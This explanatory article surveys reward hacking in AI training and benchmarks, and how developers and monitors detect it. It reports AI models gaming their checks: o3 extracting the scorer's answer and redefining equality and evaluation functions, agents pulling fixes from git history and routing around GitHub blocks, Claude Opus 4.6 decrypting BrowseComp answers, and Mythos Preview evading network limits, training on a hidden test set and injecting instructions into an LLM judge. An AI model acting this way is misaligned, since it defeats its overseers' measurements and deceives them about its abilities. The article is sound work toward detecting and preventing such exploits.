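# How AI models find exploits in rewards and tests that human reviewers miss

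## What is an exploit of a reward or a test, and where do people check for it?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach mathematics, programming and, increasingly, office work. There are too many attempts to score by hand, so developers score them automatically, but a model can sometimes earn the score without doing the task. An output or action that does this is an *exploit*, and using one is called *reward hacking*.

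### Tasks, verifiers and scores

The *reward function* is the rule that turns what the model did into a training score, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The *verifier*, or grader, is the program or model that decides whether the attempt passed. A task together with its workspace, tools and verifier forms an *environment*. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI early in 2026, describe a typical one: a copy of a software project that contains a bug, an instruction to fix it, tools for editing and running the code, and a set of tests that should pass once the bug is gone. In another, the model works in an imitation of a spreadsheet program, and the verifier compares its pivot table with a reference solution.

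A verifier can be an ordinary program, such as a test, compiler or proof checker. It can also be a trained model, such as a reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or a language model that reads an output and decides whether it is correct (an *LLM judge*). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes hybrids, which run tests and then use a learned judge to assess style or safety.

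Many training algorithms update a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Developers therefore want hard tasks that the model occasionally passes, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for at least one pass in 64 or 128 attempts. At such low pass rates, even a rare exploit can have a large effect on training, because if the only attempt in 64 to pass is an exploit, the update reinforces the exploit.

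### Why the score only stands in for the aim

Developers usually find it hard to measure what they want from a model, so they measure something close to it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some of these substitutes: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

In an early case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went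 the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The training worked as designed, but before it began the researchers had wrongly assumed that points would reflect racing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis.

Tests of finished models have the same weakness, because they use the same kinds of verifier. The model doesn't learn from an exploit during these tests, but the exploit makes the result misleading.

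### When is a task hackable?

Write V(x) = 1 if the verifier accepts an output x, and C(x) = 1 if x is correct, in the sense that it does what the people who set the task wanted. A task is *hackable* if there is some output x for which

V(x) = 1 and C(x) = 0.

Suppose a task's instruction is "write a function that sorts a list of numbers" and its verifier consists of three tests. The submitted function looks up its input in a small table of the three test inputs and their answers, and returns any other list unchanged.

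| Input | Correct output | What the lookup table returns |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] (test 1) | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [5, 4] (test 2) | [4, 5] | [4, 5] |
| [] (test 3) | [] | [] |
| [9, 7] (no test) | [7, 9] | [9, 7] |

The function passes all three tests, so V(x) = 1, but it cannot sort, so C(x) = 0. The task was therefore hackable even before anyone submitted the table.

Adding a fourth test, [9, 7], would catch this lookup table, but a table with four entries would still pass. Random inputs would work better, but their correct answers aren't written down in advance, so the verifier needs a rule for judging outputs. An obvious rule is that the output must be in ascending order. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used tests of that kind on GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues,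 2018) reports that GenProg made a buggy sorting program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. The rule must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Language models have since produced exploits similar to the lookup table. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked for a rule that explained the labels on some examples and got back a list of the labels.

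Whether C(x) is 1 can depend on facts that aren't in the code. For example, a function that sorts a list by calling the programming language's built-in sorting routine will pass any reasonable test. This is the best answer available for a company that needs sorted data, but it is an exploit if a teacher set the task as an exercise in writing the algorithm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, faced this question when it searched its own test records for cheating in 2025. CAISI's *Background* to that work uses the evaluator's intent as the standard, so whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule doesn't affect the measurement.

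No program computes C in general, or developers would use it as the verifier. For coding tasks, researchers therefore compare a submission with the *gold patch*, the reference solution that comes with the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. Rajan told Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. When the prompt did not include the gold patch, 28 of the 91 patches that passed turned out to be the gold patch (November 2026 version). For a small bug, the shortest way to pass the tests is often to fix it. Comparing with the gold patch only approximates C, since a different patch may be just as good.

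Hackability is a property of the task, so a task can be hackable even if no model has exploited it yet. To check for it, researchers use an *attacker*, a model instructed to look for exploits so that people can fix them. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which the attacker earns the reward through an exploit. Exploits are *elicited* when they come from an attacker and *spontaneous* when they come from a model instructed only to do the task. A high attack success rate is evidence that the verifier can be exploited, but it does not by itself show that models in ordinary training will use the same exploits.

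### What the reward hides

The reward depends only on V. Let p be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are exploits. The average reward is p, and the share of attempts that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 40 to 60 percent during training while q rises from 25 to 60 percent. The average reward then rises by half, but the share of correct attempts falls from 30 to 24 percent.

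Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in an idealised model of training, with a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly if, at some moment,

p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted attempts shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained because more attempts pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every attempt. Training therefore keeps rewarding the same error, and the verifier's mistakes don't cancel out as random noise would.

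Better design helps with particular tasks but offers no general guarantee. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper proves that if a model may adopt any policy, including policies that choose at random between actions, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. A constant substitute would score everything the same, so a model could learn nothing from it. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the set of possible policies is finite. The theorem covers which policies are possible, not how often real training produces a bad one.

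### Where the flaw can sit

In the boat race and the sorting task, the flaw is in a rule that somebody wrote. CAISI illustrates the general problem with a software example, in which the evaluator means "fix the issue" but the grading function measures whether the unit tests pass. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block over instead of stacking it. A stricter rule can fix such a flaw, provided that someone notices what the old rule left out.

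A learned reward model has no explicit rule to tighten. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated agent and asked which clip came closer to the goal. An algorithm fitted a reward function to their answers, and the agent trained on it. With about 900 of these judgements, the agent learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a grasping task in which the agent fooled the human evaluators by moving its simulated claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Flaws in a reward model can also come from how it generalises. According to Rogero, one that OpenAI built to favour a "Nerdy" persona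 gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins.

Even when the tests and the reward model are sound, the software around them may be faulty. Krakovna and colleagues include a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid, which a bug in the physics simulator made possible. In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to it and all its competitors. CAISI found that in its own copy of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents could open a configuration file that contained a solution. In all these cases, a reviewer who read only the tests would have found nothing wrong with them.

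### Where people check

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not enough to determine whether exploits are present. The prompts, outputs and scores look the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that uses only this record would flag exploits equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that any notion of correctness that fits the scores is possible. A person who knows what the task was for can rule out most of these. Human reviewers can contribute that knowledge before an environment goes into use, when they read what models did in it, or when an automatic system refers a decision to them.

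Before a task is used, reviewers check its instructions, tests, gold patch and workspace. By spring 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had automated the first pass over its training environments, and people made the decisions on whatever the system flagged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that new environments were arriving faster than this process could vet them. In April the company froze changes for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

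This kind of review misses flaws that nobody foresaw. A reviewer can read what the tests check but has to imagine what they would let through. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) argues that reading a coding task's test suite cannot reveal that it is too loose, because that depends on patches that do not exist yet. It instead has a model write wrong patches on purpose and runs them through the scorer that training uses. A wrong patch that passes proves the suite too loose, but a failed search proves little, since another attacker might succeed. Krakovna and colleagues trace many bad assumptions to details that "simply never occurred to the designer". Most such details look obvious once an agent has found them, a hindsight bias that Lehman and colleagues warn readers about.

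After a run, people can read *transcripts*, which record the model's actions and any visible reasoning in each attempt. They no longer have to imagine the exploit in advance, but they do have to find a transcript that contains it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. In its own search, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by fitting its code to the tests. Someone who read the transcripts for 50 of those tasks, picked at random, would have had a 59 percent chance of seeing none of the five.

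A reviewer can also see an exploit and not recognise it. The people judging the clips of the claw approved the exploit because it looked like success from that camera angle. Similarly, a special case in a long patch can look like ordinary careful programming. CAISI's automated reviewers spotted unintended solutions more reliably once they had the intended solution to compare against, and human reviewers probably need it too.

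Because people can't read everything, evaluators and developers use a *monitor*, an automatic system that reads transcripts or environments and flags suspected exploits for people to check. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a monitor in which several language models receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people validated every instance of successful cheating. While developing the system, CAISI staff preferred automatic reviewers that flagged too much, because staff could remove false alarms later.

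That arrangement depends on a human reviewer, who may dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags as false positives in its own training, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company did not say how often this happened. In August 2026 it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make the monitors more precise, so that reviewers would have fewer false alarms to sort through.

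## Which exploits have models found that developers had not foreseen?

Models found most of the best-documented exploits of 2025 and 2026 without being asked to look for them. The task designers usually had one method in mind, and their scoring worked well enough for a model that used it.

### Answers within reach

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring program computed the correct answer, compared the kernel's output with it, and timed the kernel. METR's June report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, says that o3's code searched back through the functions the scoring program was running, found the correct answer and returned it. The code also turned off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the kernel seemed to take almost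 no time.

The submission had access to the internals of the program that scored it, although the designers had expected submissions to compute their answers from the input. METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. People who attempt these tasks have a cash incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind, so testing with people was unlikely to reveal the flaw.

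METR noticed exploits in RE-Bench, one of its task collections, because some scores were implausibly high, and staff then read those runs by hand. On one RE-Bench task, an earlier version of o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. Across HCAST, another METR collection, exploits appeared in only 0.7 percent of runs. METR suspects that part of the difference arises because RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring function.

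Unclear instructions explain little of this behavior. After o3 planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On another RE-Bench task, o3 planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt did not change that rate, according to METR's results as Rogero reproduces them. METR ran each prompt only 20 times.

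The workspace can also contain the answer. SWE-bench, the family of coding benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified, gives a model a real software project as it was before someone fixed a bug, then scores the model's fix with the project's tests. The projects use git, a program that stores every change as a *commit*. SWE-bench's maintainers had code to remove the commits made after that point and believed it worked, but some of the packaged projects still contained later commits, including the one with the fix.

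*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 works on a bug in Django, a web framework. The model searched the commit history, found the commit that fixed the bug and wrote that its own copy did not have the fix yet. It then produced an identical patch, including the explanatory comments. A scanner using GPT-5.4 flagged the transcript, and a human grader gave it the same rating.

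Comparing this patch with the gold patch would not expose the exploit, because the two are the same. The code works, just as a call to the built-in sorting routine works in a programming exercise. Submitting it is an exploit only because the evaluator wanted to know whether the model could work out the fix.

The model may also have been behaving normally. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) deliberately left the git history in place to see what an agent would do. The bug description hinted that an old bug had come back, so the agent looked up the earlier fix with a single git command and followed it almost line by line. The paper points out that a human developer with the same task would do the same. The fault lies in the setup, which gave the agent access to the earlier fix.

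Other benchmarks in the SWE-bench family had the same leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports later commits in the containers of SWE-bench Multilingual, the packaged workspaces in which the agent runs. The code that built the containers had cleaned the history of Python projects, but for projects in other languages it had only removed the link to the online repository, which left the local history intact. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports later commits in the public containers of SWE-Bench-Pro. Both papers, from June 2026, measured how far scores fell after the researchers removed these commits.

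| Model | Benchmark | Fall in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 8.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | SWE-bench Multilingual | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench-Pro | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-Bench-Pro | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench-Pro | 3.32 |

Scores fall by different amounts for different models, so the leak also distorts comparisons between them. It most affects models that habitually look at a project's history. When the SWE-Bench-Pro researchers told two other models to inspect the history, the leak raised scores by 17 percent for Qwen3.6 27B and 21 percent for Qwen3-Coder Next, compared with the cleaned containers.

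Training can reinforce such a habit. Xiaomi, the Chinese company that developed MiMo-V2-Flash, ran reinforcement learning on another model, Qwen3-32B, in containers that still held the fixes. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), as training went on, the model made more use of commands such as "git log --all", which lists commits from every branch of a project.

Alibaba's Qwen team knew when it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next that agents could find the fix in a project's later commits, so it removed the branches, tags and online links that led to them. This worked at first. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how, later in training, agents reconnected the project to GitHub, where the original and its fix were public, or downloaded a fresh copy.

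Agents need the network to install software and read documentation, so the team left it on and blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". It also told the agent what it had done wrong. Staff then read transcripts and found that the exploits had effectively disappeared. The report does not explain how the team first noticed the new routes.

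A rule like this covers the routes that somebody has already seen. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper from the Qwen team, lists ways that coding agents look for existing fixes. In one example, an agent queries GitHub's search service with the exact wording of the issue. The query names the project in a search term and has no ordinary repository link, so the earlier rule might well have let it through. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the coding-model company Poolside, reports that agents turned to GitHub once the local history was clean, and that blocking the whole site was harder than expected.

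BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, had more protection. Its published answers are encrypted, which keeps them out of ordinary search results. But the key is in public source code, so someone who works out which benchmark a question comes from can decrypt the answers with a short program.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, after hundreds of failed searches the model began to suspect from the oddly specific wording that the question came from a test. It went through known benchmarks, ruling out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and identified the test as BrowseComp. It then found the encryption method and the key, and wrote its own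 decryption program. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and decrypted all the answers.

The model did this successfully on two questions and tried it on 16 more. In one of the two successes, it confirmed the answer with a normal search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. Because nobody had told the model to restrict its search, Anthropic did not treat the episode as a security problem.

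Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an improved cheating detector flagged 11 unintended solutions in the runs where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, so its benchmark score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

While training Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026, Anthropic found that the model sometimes got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports attempts in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and successes in about 0.01 percent. Anthropic found the attempts in a planned review, in which Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and researchers read the summaries. In July 2026, OpenAI models went further and attacked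 Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

### Faulty measurement

Some exploits change what the scorer measures rather than the answer. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The score is the speedup, and an expert's reference solution makes the program 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview found that the scorer called one function outside the timed part. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed part only had to look up the result.

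Suppose the original program takes 60 seconds, all of it timed, and a submission moves 59 seconds of work into the untimed function. The timer now records one second, so the submission is scored as a 60-fold speedup, but the whole program still takes 60 seconds to run. The developer who wrote the timing code had assumed that the work would stay in the timed section.

Another test asks for a forecasting model and scores it by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the forecasts and the true values. A low error is evidence of good forecasting only if the forecaster has not seen the true values. Mythos Preview found the file containing the grader's test set and trained its forecaster on it. The designers had relied on the model not looking for the file.

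Anthropic automatically checks every transcript from these tests for cheating and technical faults, and it reported both exploits as new. Earlier Claude models had attempted the same tests without using either exploit. The system card does not show that a person had reviewed the timing code or the location of the test set beforehand, so it is unclear whether a reviewer missed these flaws or nobody had looked.

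Anthropic excluded the affected trials from the final scores, and people checked every trial with a top score. That check matters because Anthropic ran each test 30 times for Opus 4.6 and usually published the best result. If a model used an exploit in 3 percent of trials, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one of the 30 trials would include it, and that trial could easily have the best score.

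METR's runs of o3 include more direct interference. In one, the scorer checked whether o3's output equaled the correct answer, and o3 returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything. In another, o3 was asked to build a system that solves programming-contest problems. It replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success, then submitted the same trivial program for every problem. Both exploits were possible because the submitted code could change the scoring code's definitions.

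In many runs of the contest task, the agent wrongly assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, because the model might have picked up the habit from exploits that worked in training, but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

### Faulty judges

When a task has no single correct output, developers often use a language model to judge the output. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, puts an agent in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and contacts. The verifier checks every action that changes something on the phone against a reference list that people wrote. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. An LLM judge decides whether the text of a message is equivalent to the reference.

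In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used an early version of this verifier as a training reward. In search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, so the result depended almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. When asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, it replied with a long series of nested conditions that named nobody, and the judge passed it.

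The judge's instructions covered ways a real answer might differ from the reference, but not text that wasn't an answer at all. The team added a general check on the style of the message, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. The paper does not explain how the team spotted the exploit.

Several independent annotators validated each Gaia2 task, and the team tested the verifier by altering the reference actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". They also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 runs, and 99 percent of the runs it accepted were correct. But those were ordinary benchmark runs by various models. Training against a judge pushes an agent toward outputs that the judge gets wrong, and accuracy on ordinary runs is weak evidence of how the judge will handle those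 outputs.

Anthropic had trouble with rewards that seem similar in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The model began to leave notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some training environments did mention one, and Anthropic believes the habit spread from them. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Honest answers often need caveats, but the reward apparently did not distinguish useful ones from padding.

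Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the model from before these habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. Its account, published in August 2026, leaves out who noticed the problem, how the honesty reward worked and whether anyone had reviewed that reward in advance. It is also unclear whether the notes to the reviewer ever earned a higher score. Anthropic calls the notes an undesirable generalisation, and they may have been a side effect of training, with no benefit to the model on most tasks.

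During internal use, an LLM judge rejected code from an early version of the same model several times, partly for good reasons and partly because of a fault in the surrounding software. The model then tried a cruder approach and added text meant to instruct the judge, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases and thought this particular attempt would fool few language models.

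A flaw in a learned reward can be slow to surface, as happened with ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

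Mentions of goblins and other creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response almost 80 times that of other responses. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored outputs with these words higher. OpenAI had wanted to reward a playful style and had not realised that it was also rewarding particular words.

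This is a borderline exploit, because an answer that mentions a goblin can still be a good answer, and OpenAI remarks that a single goblin might even be charming. But the word raised the score without improving the answer. A person who reviewed answers one at a time would have had little reason to object, since the pattern was visible only across many answers.

By the time OpenAI found the cause, the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Text containing them had also entered the training data for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction about goblins to the model's prompt in Codex.

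### How the cases came to light

Developers rarely describe what reviewers had looked at before an exploit appeared. The table covers the nine main cases.

| Case | Known checks beforehand | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| o3 returns the scorer's answer | METR tried its tasks on people and agents | Implausibly high scores |
| Fixes in SWE-bench's git history | Maintainers had code to remove later commits | For the Multilingual version, people inspected the containers |
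| Opus 4.6 decodes BrowseComp's answers | None reported | Systematic check for cheating |
| Agents find new routes to GitHub | Qwen team had closed the known routes | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview moves work outside the timed part | None reported | Systematic check of transcripts |
| Mythos Preview trains a forecaster on the test set | None reported | Systematic check of transcripts |
| Gaia2 agent overwhelms the judge with code | Annotators validated tasks, and the team tested the verifier | Seen during training, method not stated |
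| Mythos Preview adds notes and caveats | None reported | Seen during training, method not stated |
| OpenAI's reward favours goblins | None reported | Users' complaints and a researcher's own experience |

Systematic checks caught three of the nine exploits, all three at Anthropic. People found one through odd scores and another by inspecting the containers by hand. The goblins were the closest to a chance discovery, although OpenAI needed a deliberate audit to find the cause. The developers do not describe how they noticed the other three. These numbers can't show which method works best, because the table omits exploits that nobody caught and any that a company caught but did not disclose.

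Few of the exploits required a rare skill. Models read a project's history, searched the web, moved a calculation or wrote more caveats, all of which can be reasonable things to do. These actions became exploits because the designers had assumed, without writing it down, that models could not get the fix, that the work would happen during the timed period, or that a message to the user would be an attempt to answer. Blocking one method often left another available, as the Qwen team found with GitHub.

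METR's tasks and Gaia2 are the clearest examples of flaws that got through human testing, though nobody has shown in either case that a reviewer examined the faulty part and approved it. The other cases show that developers failed to foresee an exploit, but they are much weaker evidence that a careful reviewer would have missed it.

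## How many flaws do models find in tests that people had already checked?

Researchers can compare people with models more directly by having a model attack tasks that people have already reviewed. Most of the evidence comes from coding benchmarks. Their makers have published how people checked the tasks, and anyone can run a suspicious patch to see what it does.

### What people checked in SWE-bench Verified

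The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and its tests from the change that fixed each bug. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while others pass both times and are there to catch fixes that break something else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI used the most severe label, so one objection was enough to remove a task. The screening removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

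OpenAI suspected that the benchmark made models look worse than they were, so it designed the screen mainly to catch problems that would cause this. It asked the developers whether the issue description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A task is hackable when its tests have the opposite flaw and accept wrong solutions. A test suite that accepted everything would have earned the best possible label. Developers could report tests that were easy to game, but only in a free-form field for other major problems.

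OpenAI published one task as an example of a good task. A function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the check added with the fix uses only that expression. The annotator gave the tests the top rating because they would "cover all possible solutions". They may well cover all correct solutions, but a patch that recognised this string and returned the expected answer would also pass the new check.

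The developers who checked the tests often missed even the type of error they were looking for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details or functions not mentioned in the issue.

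### How engineers repaired SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, whose fixes often span several files. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published a repaired version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

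After two earlier rounds of fixes, one model compared each task's instruction with its tests and gold patch, without running anything. Another model read failed attempts by four agent setups and looked for failures caused by flaws in the task. These audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the flags were right. If an engineer changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text. A final review led to changes in 340 more tasks, mostly to grading files. In total, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

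Most of the 480 affected tasks had defects that could make correct solutions fail. Only 34 had insufficient tests as their main defect. One of these tasks was to add a cache to a program called flipt. Its tests covered only what happens when the cache fails, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks and repaired the other by adding a single check.

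The team also made it harder to cheat through the workspace. In an earlier round, a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those still passed once the team blocked the site. The new version cuts off the network while the agent works, except for the connection to the model, and scores each patch in a clean container.

In the last check of the whole set, the gold patch passed every task and an empty patch failed every task. This shows that each task's tests accept at least one correct solution, but it is little evidence that they reject wrong ones, since an empty patch is about the easiest wrong answer to reject.

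### How Rajan's audit works

Rajan looked for wrong patches that the tests accept. The audit started with the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and dropped one because its gold patch failed in the test setup. The other 49 come from two projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Each task goes through four steps:

1. The attacker reads the issue, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which the prompt labels as the fix it must not submit. It writes up to three patches that should pass without solving the issue, and rates its confidence in each.
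2. Patches with a confidence of at least 7 out of 10 go through SWE-bench's own scoring software.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the gold patch, ignoring spacing and comments, and removes any that match.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a *probe*, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The probe runs twice on the gold patch, to exclude inputs whose results vary, and once on each remaining patch. If a patch gives a different result from the gold patch on any input, it counts as an exploit.

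With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 tasks. The text comparison removed five patches, which ruled out three tasks. In the probes, 2 of the other 20 patches behaved like the gold patch. That left 18 patches on 11 hackable tasks out of 49, or 22.4 percent. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, had no such check and reported 28.6 percent for the same tasks. Sonnet 4's attack on the 50 tasks cost $1.43.

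One of the Django tasks shows why the last step is necessary. A web response should contain the bytes that a program puts in it, but Django did not properly convert bytes held in a *memoryview*, a Python object that gives access to data without copying it. The gold patch converts memoryviews to ordinary bytes. The test puts the word "memoryview" into such an object and checks that the response contains that word. All three patches that Sonnet 4 wrote passed.

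| Content of the memoryview | Gold patch | Patch A: always returns the word "memoryview" | Patch B: decodes the content as text, then encodes it again | Patch C: uses another built-in conversion to bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "memoryview" (the test) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Any other text | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Binary data that is not valid text | Correct | Wrong | Error | Correct |

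Patch A is an obvious exploit, much like the lookup table for sorting. Patch C is a correct fix written differently, so comparing the text would not have shown that it was correct. Patch B is harder to judge by eye. It looks reasonable and works on text, but it fails on binary data from a database, which is what the issue was about.

The probe caught the error in patch B but did not mark the failing input as one that the issue describes. Rajan read the same patch and thought the issue did describe that input. This matters for the paper's stricter rate, which counts a task only if a patch fails on an input that the issue states. That rate depends on a model's labels, and the label here was probably too lenient.

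### How the rate depends on the attacker

Rajan then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 5.5, first with the same prompt and then without the excerpt from the gold patch. Each version ran three times.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks (of 49) | Hackable on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
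| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no gold patch | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

In the three runs with the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 found an exploit at least once in 35 of the 49 tasks. The tests had not changed since Sonnet 4 attacked them, so a hackability rate means little unless we know which model attacked the tests and what it could see.

A model in training would not normally see the gold patch, so the 32.0 percent rate is closer to its situation, although this attacker still saw the tests. The 57.8 percent rate is fairer for a comparison with reviewers, who can usually read both the tests and the gold patch before a task is released.

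Without the gold patch, the attacker's passing patches were also less likely to be exploits. The 28 correct fixes mentioned earlier made up 31 percent of them, compared with 4 percent (6 of 141) when the prompt included the excerpt. The attacker sometimes labeled these patches as real fixes, naming one "Copy right matrix (minimal true fix)".

Some of these fixes may have come from memory. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short piece of the description of a Django task that is among Rajan's 49, and the model reproduced the gold patch.

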